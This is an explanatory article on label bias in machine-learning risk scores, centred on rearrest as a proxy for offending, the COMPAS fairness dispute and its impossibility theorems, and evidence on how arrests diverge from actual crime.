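# Recorded labels and deserved outcomes in machine learning: arrests as a stand-in for crime, and the label-bias critique

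## How decision systems learn from recorded outcomes

Courts, prisons, hospitals and welfare agencies use statistical models to score people for risk, need or merit. Developers build these models from records of earlier cases, such as who was arrested again, whose medical care cost the most, or which claimants an inspector found to have broken a rule. Machine learning researchers call each recorded outcome a label. A label can differ from the conduct or need it stands for, and both can differ from what the person ought to receive. Researchers use the term label bias when labels differ systematically from the underlying conduct or need, especially when they differ more for one group than another. Critics argue that label bias distorts both a model's predictions and the tests of whether those predictions are fair, because the tests usually rely on the same records. Much of the argument concerns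 criminal risk assessment, where the label is usually an arrest.

### From past cases to a decision

Developers usually build such a model through supervised learning. They collect two kinds of information about past cases. The inputs, or features, are facts that a decision-maker could have known at the time, such as the person's age, prior arrests and current charge. The label, usually written Y, is what the records later showed, such as 1 if the person had a new arrest within two years and 0 if not. A fitting procedure then searches for a rule that turns each past case's inputs into a number as close as possible to its label. The same rule produces a score for a new person, whose label nobody knows yet.

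The score approximates what Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call the true risk, r(x) = Pr(Y = 1 | X = x), which is the probability that the label is 1 for a person with inputs x. "True" here is relative to the label, so if Y stands for arrest, r(x) is the true risk of arrest.

A score becomes a decision only when someone sets a threshold, and the choice of threshold depends on how harmful each of the two possible mistakes is. If a judge is deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial, and detention does harm c while preventing a crime has value b, detention is worthwhile on average when the risk r(x) is at least c/b. If preventing a crime is worth twice the harm of a detention, the threshold is 50 percent; if it is worth four times the harm, the threshold is 25 percent. The threshold therefore openly reflects a value judgement. The choice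 of label is also a judgement, but a less visible one, because the fitting procedure has no information about what lies behind the recorded outcomes.

Agencies are still adopting systems of this kind. Cartwright (2026) reported in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that Michigan's prison department would begin a pilot on 1 December 2026 at selected men's facilities, using technology from the nonprofit Recidiviz. The system predicts future violence, and its predictions help determine a prisoner's security level, which affects how freely he can move and which programmes he can join. The department expects its predictions to become about 30 percent more accurate, but did not explain in its announcement how it calculated this figure. Calculating any such figure requires a record of violence to check the predictions against.

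### Counting errors

The counting starts from a confusion table, which sorts people by their score and the label later recorded for them. Here is one for 1,000 imaginary defendants in Group A, each scored as low or high risk.

| Group A | Low score | High score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest (Y = 0) | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| New arrest (Y = 1) | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

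The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome (here 400 of 1,000, or 40 percent). The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flagged as high risk (200 of 600, or 33 percent). The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool did not flag (100 of 400, or 25 percent). The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who had the outcome (300 of 500, or 60 percent).

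The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both involve the 200 people in the top right cell. The false positive rate matters to a defendant who will not be arrested again, because it is the chance that the tool will flag someone like him anyway. A judge looking at a high score needs the positive predictive value, the chance that the flagged person will have a new arrest.

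Each measure can be used to test fairness between groups. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) defines the three tests relevant here. Error rate balance requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values. Calibration requires that, at every score, people have the outcome equally often whatever their group. In Group A, 60 percent of high scorers and 20 percent of low scorers had a new arrest, so the tool is calibrated between Group A and another group only if that group has the same percentages.

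### The COMPAS dispute

These measures became the subject of a public dispute in May 2016, when Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) argued in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the American news organisation ProPublica, that a widely used risk assessment tool was biased against Black defendants. The tool was COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a product of Northpointe, which now trades as Equivant. It scores defendants from 1 to 10 using more than 100 factors, which do not include race.

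ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* uses this method. The reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept those assessed before trial, and matched them by name and date of birth to the county's criminal records up to April 2016. They found wrong matches in just under 4 percent of a random sample of 400 cases. For most of the analysis, they defined recidivism as a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as predictions of recidivism. The counts below are for the two largest groups of defendants with two years of follow-up.

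| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica argued that the scores were biased. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have received a medium or high score. Among people with a new arrest, White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

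Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion. The company held that the right test was predictive parity, on which the figures in the last row are close. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp took a similar view in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, without endorsing the product. They found that 29 percent of White and 35 percent of Black defendants in the low category had a new arrest, compared with 53 and 56 percent in the medium category and 73 and 75 percent in the high one. The rates could be closer still for single scores. *A computer program used for bail and sentencing decisions was labeled biased*, a newspaper analysis by Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2016), found that 60 percent of White and 61 percent of Black defendants with a score of 7 reoffended, by which it meant a recorded rearrest.

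Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica tested COMPAS's recidivism scales on people awaiting trial, when the scales were meant for people already under supervision after their cases had ended. That is a fair complaint about the tool's use, but Broward County did administer those scales to pretrial defendants. They also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. But when ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of recidivism, the ratio of false positive rates rose to about three to one, and Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the range of possible cut-offs.

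Other recorded differences between the defendants account for only part of the gap. In Chouldechova's analysis, among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.72.

### Why the two tests conflict

Both sides had calculated correctly, and the arithmetic for a second imaginary group shows how this is possible. Group B also has 1,000 members, but its base rate is 30 percent, compared with 40 percent in Group A. If the tool is perfectly calibrated between the groups, 60 percent of high scorers and 20 percent of low scorers in Group B have a new arrest, as in Group A. To produce 300 new arrests at those percentages, Group B must have 250 high scorers and 750 low scorers.

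| Group B | Low score | High score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest (Y = 0) | 600 | 100 | 700 |
| New arrest (Y = 1) | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is 100 of 700, or 14 percent, in Group B, compared with 33 percent in Group A. The false negative rate is 150 of 300, or 50 percent, in Group B, compared with 25 percent in Group A. A high score means the same thing in both groups, but the error rates differ in the same direction as in Broward County.

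Equalizing the error rates again would make a flag correspond to a different chance of a new arrest in each group. To match Group A's error rates, the tool would have to flag 225 of the 300 people in Group B with a new arrest and about 233 of the 700 without one. Only 49 percent of those 458 flagged people would have a new arrest, compared with 60 percent of those flagged in Group A.

Chouldechova puts the link into one equation. Let p be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR the two error rates. In a group of N people the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × p × N. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p) × N people without the outcome gives

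FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the tool's flags are never wrong. Chouldechova calculated that if the positive predictive value for Black defendants in the Broward data were set equal to that for White defendants, matching the false positive rates as well would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70 percent.

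Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version for scores that are probabilities. Their version requires strict calibration, so that, for example, 30 percent of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 have the outcome. It also requires that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and that people without it do too. These two balance conditions generalise equal error rates.

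Algebra shows why a score generally cannot meet all these conditions at once. Under strict calibration, a group's average score equals its base rate p. If u is the average score of people without the outcome and v is the average score of people with it, then (1 − p)u + pv = p, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = u/(1 − v). If u and v are the same in both groups, the base rates must therefore be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1, so u = 0, v = 1 and the fraction u/(1 − v) is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the conditions approximately requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. COMPAS had neither, since the recorded base rates in Broward County were 12 percentage points apart and ProPublica found that the tool correctly ranked the risk of a pair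 of defendants about 64 percent of the time.

The theorem does not settle which test should be given up. Corbett-Davies and Goel would give up equal error rates. They argue that groups with different base rates have different distributions of risk, so a single threshold will normally produce different error rates even if it is fair. In their model of violent rearrest in Broward County, equalizing false positive rates would mean replacing a common threshold of 25 percent with thresholds of 17 percent for White defendants and 31 percent for Black defendants. They do not consider calibration sufficient for fairness either. A bank that scored applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history, could have calibrated scores and still turn away creditworthy people from poor districts.

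Unequal error rates still affect people, even when they follow from arithmetic. Chouldechova considers a rule under which a high score brings the maximum penalty and a low score the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between the groups then equals the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's rates and a gap of 12 months, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve on average about two and a half months more than White defendants with no new arrest. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who thought it hard to give up scores that mean the same thing for each group, concluded that courts should look for policies that do less damage when a prediction is wrong, such as electronic monitoring in place of money bail.

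Later work has mostly extended the result. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair. In experiments on the COMPAS data, *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found that methods for reducing one measure of unfairness tended to increase both another measure and total unfairness. The total fell as models used more inputs and became more accurate. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) avoids the conflict by dropping the premise that base rates are fixed in advance. If people decide whether to comply in response to the classification rule, the rule affects base rates, and some rules can achieve both error rate balance and predictive parity.

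### The shared yardstick

Both sides agreed throughout the dispute on what counted as an error. ProPublica counted a false positive whenever a defendant with a medium or high score had no new arrest on record within two years. It took the two-year window from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which states that the score predicts "a new misdemeanor or felony offense" in that period. Northpointe used the same data, as did Flores and colleagues. Kleinberg and colleagues gave arrest within a fixed time as their example of what they meant by the "correct" answer for a criminal defendant.

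The guide refers to an offence, but the data record an arrest. Chouldechova conceded that the outcome of interest was reoffending, which nobody had observed, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues warned that rearrest might be a biased measure. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, later reanalysed the COMPAS figures with that possibility in mind. In 2016, though, both sides used two-year rearrest as the ground truth, the data that an evaluator treats as correct. *Machine Bias* opened with an 18-year-old whom COMPAS had rated high risk. According to a caption, she "did not reoffend", but the reporters knew only that she had faced no new charges.

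## What a label can stand for: the record, the conduct and the deserved outcome

The record, the conduct and the deserved outcome are different things. Even if ProPublica's reporters had known whether the 18-year-old reoffended, they could not have concluded from that alone what the court should have done with her.

### Three levels and two gaps

The label, Y, is the outcome in the data, such as a new arrest within two years. The true outcome, Y*, is the event or state that developers want the label to represent, such as a new offence, whether or not anyone recorded it. The deserved outcome, D, is the decision a person should receive under the right standard for that decision.

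*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses Y and Y* in this way. Its examples include the cost of care as a label for medical need, rearrest for recidivism, and supervisors' reviews for job performance. Each is a proxy label, because developers use it in place of something they cannot observe.

The standard for D depends on the decision. *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice* (2022) assumes a simple standard for verdicts, that guilty defendants deserve conviction and innocent defendants deserve acquittal. Other decisions depend on need or entitlement. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) notes that a lottery winner may be entitled to millions without deserving them. Deserving something in this narrow sense means meriting it because of what one did. D is broader and also includes the winner's payout.

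A measurement gap separates Y from Y*, and a moral gap separates Y* from D. Researchers can study the measurement gap by looking for offences that the police never recorded. More facts about offending would not close the moral gap, because people can agree on what someone did and still disagree about what they deserve. Y* is an event and D is a decision, so comparing them requires a rule that links them, such as "detain everyone who would otherwise reoffend". The moral gap consists of the cases in which that rule and the right standard lead to different decisions.

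Suppose the police charge a man, Ellis, with stealing a coat. A judge releases him before trial, and over the next two years he shoplifts twice without being caught. The record shows no arrest (Y = 0), although he did reoffend (Y* = 1). Under the linking rule, the record favours release and his conduct favours detention. But the law presumes defendants innocent, so the standard is to reserve detention for those at greatest risk of missing court or committing another crime (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*). A risk of petty theft hardly puts Ellis in that group, so he deserved release. The record favoured the right decision only because it missed the thefts, which the linking rule would have wrongly treated as grounds for detention.

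Changing a few facts produces other combinations.

| What happens | Y | Y* | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis shoplifts and nobody catches him | 0 | 1 | Release |
| Police arrest Ellis for a theft that someone else committed | 1 | 0 | Release |
| Police arrest Ellis for a theft that he did commit | 1 | 1 | Release |
| The judge hears strong evidence that Ellis plans to attack a witness, but he falls ill and never tries | 0 | 0 | Detain |

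The mistaken arrest is purely a measurement problem. In the last two rows, the record is accurate and the discrepancy is entirely moral. D depends on the risk the judge could assess at the hearing, and later events do not change that risk.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Chouldechova and others proposed. The test is to suppose that a model predicts the label perfectly, then consider what concerns remain. A perfect predictor of rearrest would still flag Ellis in both versions where police arrest him. A perfect predictor of reoffending would not flag him for the theft he did not commit, but would still flag him for the petty theft he did.

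The moral gap can also be defined statistically. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, measure unfairness as the probability that the recorded decision differs from the deserved one. They call it discrimination when people do not receive a favourable decision they deserve, and preferential treatment when people receive one they do not deserve. They write the deserved decision as Y*, which can confuse readers who know that symbol as the true outcome. Their data differ from court data because the label is itself a decision, such as a hire or a loan.

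In Zhang and colleagues' loan example, a bank's rule combines income, debt and missed payments. The deserved decision, D, is the one the rule would give if lenders applied it faithfully. Zhang and colleagues require D to be independent of race or gender given these facts, but they concede that a coin toss would also meet this requirement. The content of D therefore comes from the bank's rule, and any error in the rule carries over to D.

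### Testing whether a measure fits

Psychologists and political scientists have long had to judge whether a number measures something they cannot observe. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to algorithmic decisions. A construct is an abstract quality such as intelligence or risk to public safety. An operationalization is a procedure for measuring the construct, such as checking whether someone was rearrested. Construct validity is how well the resulting measurements reflect the construct.

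Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of validity, along with test–retest reliability (whether a measurement is repeatable). The table applies all eight to rearrest as a measure of risk to public safety. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS under face, content, convergent and consequential validity, and the other applications follow from their definitions.

| Test | What it asks | Rearrest as a measure of risk to public safety |
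|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Do repeated measurements agree if the construct has not changed? | A police crackdown can raise the chance of rearrest for someone who poses the same risk as before. |
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Broadly yes. Someone with several new arrests seems likelier to be dangerous than someone with none. |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Rearrest omits crimes that lead to no arrest, includes false arrests and gives shoplifting the same value as assault. |
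| Convergent validity | Does the measure agree with established measures of the same construct? | Agreement with another score based on arrests is weak evidence, because both may share the same error. |
| Discriminant validity | Does the measure pick up other constructs by mistake? | Rearrest should not rise with the number of patrols on a person's street unless his risk rises too. |
| Predictive validity | Does the measure predict related facts that its designers did not build in? | Rearrest should predict harm that other bodies record, such as injuries that hospitals treat after assaults. |
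| Hypothesis validity | Does the measure support well-founded hypotheses about the construct? | Offending generally declines with age, so rearrest should decline too. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on the measurements? | Detaining people because of a predicted rearrest can reinforce any bias in policing. |

As a measure of public safety, rearrest fails most clearly on content validity, partly because people may understand public safety as freedom from violence or as freedom from all crime. Jacobs and Wallach want developers to state which meaning they are measuring, but don't insist that everyone agree on one.

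Passing some validity tests is only weak evidence that arrests track danger. For example, rearrest could decline with age simply because officers pay less attention to older people. Predictive validity is also different from accuracy on new cases from the same records. A tool could forecast arrests almost perfectly in those cases without showing whether arrests track danger.

More persuasive evidence comes from outside the arrest records. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate this with a study by Obermeyer and others of a health care model that used future costs to measure patients' needs. Black and White patients with comparable predicted costs did not have comparable health. The researchers could find this because they had data on health as well as costs, whereas courts seldom have a second, independent record of what a defendant did.

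Consequential validity differs from the other tests because a measurement can be accurate and still fail it. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of a kitchen designer who sets a counter's height by a person's standing height. If that person uses a wheelchair, the counter is out of reach even if the measurement was accurate. This test applies to the moral gap as well as the measurement gap.

### Five problems that are easy to confuse

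"Biased data" can refer to several different problems, each with its own remedy.

**Random label noise** is error that has nothing to do with who the person is. Jacobs and Wallach explain it with height. If each reading equals the true height h plus an error ε that averages zero, the mean of many readings approaches h. A court clerk who accidentally enters the wrong outcome in 5 percent of files, chosen at random, makes the same kind of error. Errors in a yes-or-no label do not cancel out completely, though. A group with a true reoffending rate of 20 percent would appear to have a rate of 23 percent, because most of the wrong entries would be for people who did not reoffend. But the mistakes would not change which of two groups has the higher rate.

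**Label bias** is systematic error in the label. Jacobs and Wallach cite a finding that men and women both exaggerate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would not remove that error. Similarly, if 40 percent of released defendants reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, but police arrest half of the reoffenders in one and a quarter in the other, the recorded rates would be 20 and 10 percent. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives a medical example, underdiagnosis among patients with poor access to care.

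Researchers have often assumed that errors in labels are random, according to *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), although evidence on arrests and offending suggests otherwise. In measurement theory, random error is a problem of reliability and systematic error is a problem of validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies the same distinction to language models that judge other systems' output. Guerdan and colleagues call label bias "outcome measurement error". Some writers treat "target variable bias" as another synonym, but Guerdan and colleagues use it for a family of five problems that includes both label bias and selective labels.

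**Feature bias** is the same kind of error in an input. A defendant from a heavily patrolled street may have more prior arrests than someone from a less patrolled street who has committed the same offences. If the policing does not change, it can distort the later label in the same direction, making the inaccurate input seem to predict well.

**Selective labels** are missing for some people because of an earlier decision. A court can observe whether a defendant is rearrested on bail only if a judge releases him. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the ideal label as what each defendant would have done if released. No record of this exists for defendants who stayed in jail.

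**Injustice that shapes conduct** can remain even when every measurement is perfect. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call this historical bias. Even a flawless record of crime, they note, might reflect historical factors that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, extend a framework by Friedler and colleagues to make a similar distinction in hiring. Two people with equal potential may develop unequal abilities because one went to a better school, which Hertweck and colleagues call Life's Bias. Measurement bias arises later, if a CV misrepresents the abilities the candidates now have. A better label cannot remove Life's Bias, because the difference in abilities is already present in Y*. Whether that difference should affect D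 is a moral question, and Hertweck and colleagues leave open whether Life's Bias is always unjust.

Misdiagnosing why a model performs badly can waste a lot of effort. In a hypothetical from Suresh and Guttag, an engineer finds that a smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, and she fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that rates female job candidates poorly, so he also collects more data on women, but the model doesn't improve. His labels are human assessments of the candidates rather than their actual qualifications, and the new labels contain the same bias as the old ones.

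### The history of "ground truth"

Calling a label "ground truth" makes these distinctions easy to miss. According to Woodhouse's *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, the term has military origins. *Ground truth to fake geographies* (Gil-Fournier and Parikka, 2020) connects its history to aerial reconnaissance. Specialists in remote sensing, who study the earth from aircraft and satellites, have used it since the 1960s. One of its meanings there is the literal one, information measured at ground level rather than inferred from an image. An analyst who thinks a patch of an image shows wheat can send someone to look at the field.

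Even in that field, the term "ground truth" overstates how reliable the data are. Woodhouse would abandon it but allows that it may have some validity in crop mapping. Foody, in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, used simulations to show that errors in the ground data can make a map's apparent accuracy very different from its real accuracy.

In machine learning, developers can call a label ground truth even when nobody has checked whether it is correct. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021) distinguishes cases where the truth is available, cases where it exists but is unavailable, and cases where it does not exist. Reoffending falls in the second category, since the police may not catch the offender. The deserved outcome, D, is harder to classify. Someone who judges decisions against it is using it as a moral ground truth, but observation alone could not confirm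 it without an argument about the right standard.

### Does constructed mean arbitrary?

A more radical criticism applies to all labels, even those collected carefully. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that all ground truths are human constructions. Someone has to decide where and when to observe, which features to record, which labels to allow and who assigns them. Different decisions would produce a different ground truth for the same task.

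One example from Högberg and colleagues is a model that classified the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain. It was only 74 percent accurate, so the investigators assigned the same pixels to five broader classes and trained a new classifier, which reached 92 percent. Telling five classes apart is easier than telling 14 apart. Högberg and colleagues argue that nobody can say which ground truth is right without knowing what it will be used for. People choosing a landing site for a rover, for example, would have to decide how much accuracy they need and which distinctions matter. Högberg and colleagues call the resulting reliability "situated", meaning it holds only in a given context. They recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing the results.

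Jaton (2021), in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, describes the choice of what a label stands for as "arbitrary (but justifiable)". He argues that a learning system needs some reference point from outside the data. He cites the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who showed in 1980 that a system with no prior assumptions could classify new cases no better than by looking them up among the old ones. In a later essay for Issues in Science and Technology, *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, Jaton drops the qualification and infers that ground-truth datasets are "limited and arbitrary" from the fact that people deliberately construct them.

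That doesn't follow, because people can have good reasons for a choice they could have made differently. Such a choice is contingent but not arbitrary. If a rover could cross one type of terrain but would sink in another, a landing map should keep the two separate, even if merging them improved accuracy. Högberg and colleagues also describe a mushroom dataset whose creators labelled species of unknown edibility as poisonous. That label is useful to someone deciding what to eat, but it could inflate an estimate of how many species are poisonous. In both cases the purpose gives people a reason to prefer some categories over others, and once they have fixed the categories, which labels are correct depends partly on the terrain or the mushrooms themselves.

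The label-bias critique depends on this difference. The two-year window in the COMPAS data and ProPublica's exclusion of traffic tickets are both constructions. Legislatures also construct the category of crime by deciding what to prohibit. But once they have decided, whether Ellis stole a coat does not depend on whether an officer arrested him. If every label were arbitrary, critics could not say that rearrest misrepresents offending, because there would be no fact about who had offended.

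### Labelling as measurement

Some labels may have no single fact behind them. People can disagree about whether a comment is offensive without any of them making a mistake. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical method for telling such disagreement from error. They begin with a model of how person i labels item j on occasion t:

propensity to label correctly = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt.

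Here μ_j is the item's true label, β_j its difficulty, ρ_i the labeller's lasting tendencies and σ_ijt passing influences such as tiredness. Another function converts the sum into a probability. To allow for more than one truth, Chew and colleagues replace μ_j with μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is a stable difference in how that labeller interprets that item.

They applied the approach to 500 pairs of sentences. Four people had judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their answers. Two months later the same people assessed all the answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

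When Chew and colleagues treated the consensus as correct, the odds of an error were about nine times as high for ambiguous items as for other items. Part of that difference comes from their method, because they identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. When they instead counted an error only where labellers later rejected their own answers, the error rate varied greatly between labellers but hardly at all between items. They concluded that a model with several coherent interpretations fits this task better than a model with one shared truth.

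Their third analysis gives that conclusion less support. It estimated how likely each person was to accept each other person's answers. By their criteria, variance in a clear case of individual truths would be much greater between labellers, and between labeller-judge pairs, than between items. The estimates were 0.02 for labellers, 0.23 for pairs and 0.94 for items. The largest estimate, 1.16, was for judges, which could simply mean that some were stricter than others. Chew and colleagues caution that shared habits or training can look like shared interpretations, and that they studied only one task.

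The method also requires several people to label the same item. An arrest is usually one decision about one event, without a second group of officers independently judging the same suspect. Arrest records alone are therefore not enough to separate the officers' tendencies from the suspect's conduct.

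## How well arrests and convictions measure offending

Researchers test how well arrests track offending by comparing them with surveys of victims and offenders and with police reports of solved and unsolved crimes. The results vary by offence. For drug offences, arrests differ by race much more than drug use does. For violence, the racial make-up of the people police arrest is close to that of the offenders victims describe, but the chance of arrest varies widely between places and between kinds of violence.

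### From offence to record

Suppose a man robs a woman in the street. She may call the police. If she does, an officer has to accept her account and record a robbery, and the police then have to identify and arrest a suspect. A prosecutor decides whether to pursue the charge, and a conviction requires a guilty plea or verdict. A case can drop out at any of these steps, and some steps can also add errors.

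Many offences never reach arrest records because nobody reports them. According to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Key Findings from the 2024 NCVS*, which uses the US government's survey of crime victims, police learned of 73 percent of robberies in 2024 but only 24 percent of rapes and sexual assaults. Drug possession usually has no victim to report it. Police discover it by stopping and searching people, so the number of cases they find depends on where officers spend their time. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) describes research by Chen and others, who found that officers spend disproportionate time in mostly Black blocks, even after allowing for population density and limited measures of local crime.

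*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) states that police can also reject a report as unfounded, and that the national data on crime incidents leave out such cases. When police record an offence, their chance of making an arrest depends partly on whether the victim knew the offender. The paper also cites evidence that wrongful arrests may be a considerable share of all arrests, even for the most serious offences, but the incident data do not identify them.

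Even after an arrest, officers have some choice about what goes on record. They can formally book a young person or settle the matter with counselling and a call to the parents. Raphael and Rozo, whose study the National Academies cite, found that police were more likely to book Black youths than other youths arrested on the same charges.

The National Academies therefore list four possible sources of a racial difference in arrest rates: differences in offending, in how often people report the offence, in the chance that an offender is arrested, and in the chance that an innocent person is arrested. The last three are forms of label bias, because they can produce a difference in arrest rates even when there is no difference in offending.

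The share of offences that lead to an arrest is the detection rate. Leaving wrongful arrests aside, it is a product of three probabilities:

detection rate = P(police learn of the offence) × P(they record it) × P(they arrest the offender).

The table gives a rough idea of its size by multiplying national reporting rates for 2024 by arrest rates that Fogliato and colleagues calculated from 2007–2016 data for 16 states. It assumes that police recorded every offence they heard about. The years, places and definitions do not match exactly, so only the large differences are informative.

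| Offence | Reported to police | Arrest, if recorded | Approximate detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggravated assault | 69% | 50% | 35% |
| Simple assault | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Robbery | 73% | 24% | 18% |
| Rape | 24% | 24% | 6% |

At these rates, a man with a 30 percent chance of committing one aggravated assault has about a 10 percent chance of being arrested for it, while a man with a 30 percent chance of committing one rape has about a 2 percent chance. Someone who judged them by arrests alone would conclude that the second man was much less likely to reoffend.

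The label in most risk tools records whether a person had any new arrest, so it also depends on how often he offends. If police detect each offence independently with probability q, the chance of at least one arrest after n offences is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 20 percent in one neighbourhood and 10 percent in another, someone who offends once is twice as likely to be arrested in the first. After ten offences, the chances are 89 and 65 percent, so the ratio falls to about 1.4 while the gap grows from 10 to 24 percentage points. In practice, detection is not independent. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on a small group of people who commit more than 100 crimes a year and have a low chance of arrest for each one.

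### Four independent yardsticks

Researchers have four main ways to learn about offending without relying on arrests.

| Yardstick | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Victim survey | Interviewers ask people about crimes against them, whether or not they told the police | Murder, drug offences and offenders whom the victim never saw |
| Self-report survey | Interviewers ask people which offences they have committed | Offences that people hide or forget, and groups that the survey did not sample |
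| Police incident data | Police record the details of each crime they know about, whether or not they make an arrest | Crimes that never come to police attention or that police reject as unfounded |
| Field observation | Researchers watch officers deal with the public | Offences that never lead to an encounter, and what officers do when nobody is watching |

The main American victim survey, the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), covers people aged 12 or older. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) reports that the survey's 2018 data include interviews from 151,055 households. Interviewers ask victims of violence to describe the offender's race. Victims did so in 86 percent of violent incidents, but their perceptions can be wrong. Interviewers do not ask the same question about burglary or car theft, because the victim has rarely seen the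 thief. As the National Academies point out, victim reports therefore cannot be used to check the racial make-up of arrests for property or drug offences.

Self-report surveys can cover those offences. Researchers can also use them to follow the same people over time and compare what each person reports doing with what the police recorded. The National Academies cite a study by Crutchfield and others in which Black eighth graders were nearly twice as likely as White eighth graders to have had contact with the police. Differences in the offences they admitted explained only part of that gap. But Fogliato and colleagues note that researchers have mostly collected self-reports from young people in particular places, such as adolescents in Philadelphia and in Maricopa County, Arizona, and the results may not apply to older defendants elsewhere.

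Police incident data are far more extensive. In the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), police agencies send the FBI details of each crime, including the offender's race if known. Researchers can therefore calculate what share of known offenders of each race the police arrested. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), participating agencies served 89.5 percent of the population covered by its crime reporting programme. But NIBRS has no identifiers for individual offenders, so researchers cannot use it to check whether a particular defendant reoffended after release.

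### Drug offences and disorder

The gap between arrests and conduct is easiest to see for drugs. *An unjust burden* (2023), a review of racial disparities in American criminal justice, describes drug use as similar across racial and ethnic groups, while police arrest Black people on drug charges at much higher rates than White people. The basic reasoning is simple. Ignoring wrongful arrests,

ratio of arrest rates = ratio of offending rates × ratio of detection rates.

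If two groups offend equally often, the ratio of offending rates is 1, and any difference in arrests comes from detection.

However, groups with similar rates of drug use may not offend equally often. When a survey asks whether people used a drug in the past year, someone who used it once and someone who used it every day give the same answer, although the daily user broke the law far more often. Drug arrests also include arrests for selling, and some groups may be less willing than others to admit drug use to an interviewer. These problems make the size of the detection gap uncertain, but its direction is less doubtful because it fits other research on offences that police look for on their own initiative. Fogliato and colleagues describe "ample evidence" that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for offences such as drug and traffic violations.

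The gap can exist even if no officer is prejudiced. Someone who buys drugs on a street corner is easier to catch than someone who buys them in a private house, and police may patrol the corner because residents asked them to. If police detect the street buyer more often, arrests overstate his drug use relative to the other buyer's, and this is label bias whatever the reason for the patrol. The National Academies' *Proactive Policing* (2018) similarly distinguishes racial disparity, an outcome that differs by race, from racial bias in officers' behaviour.

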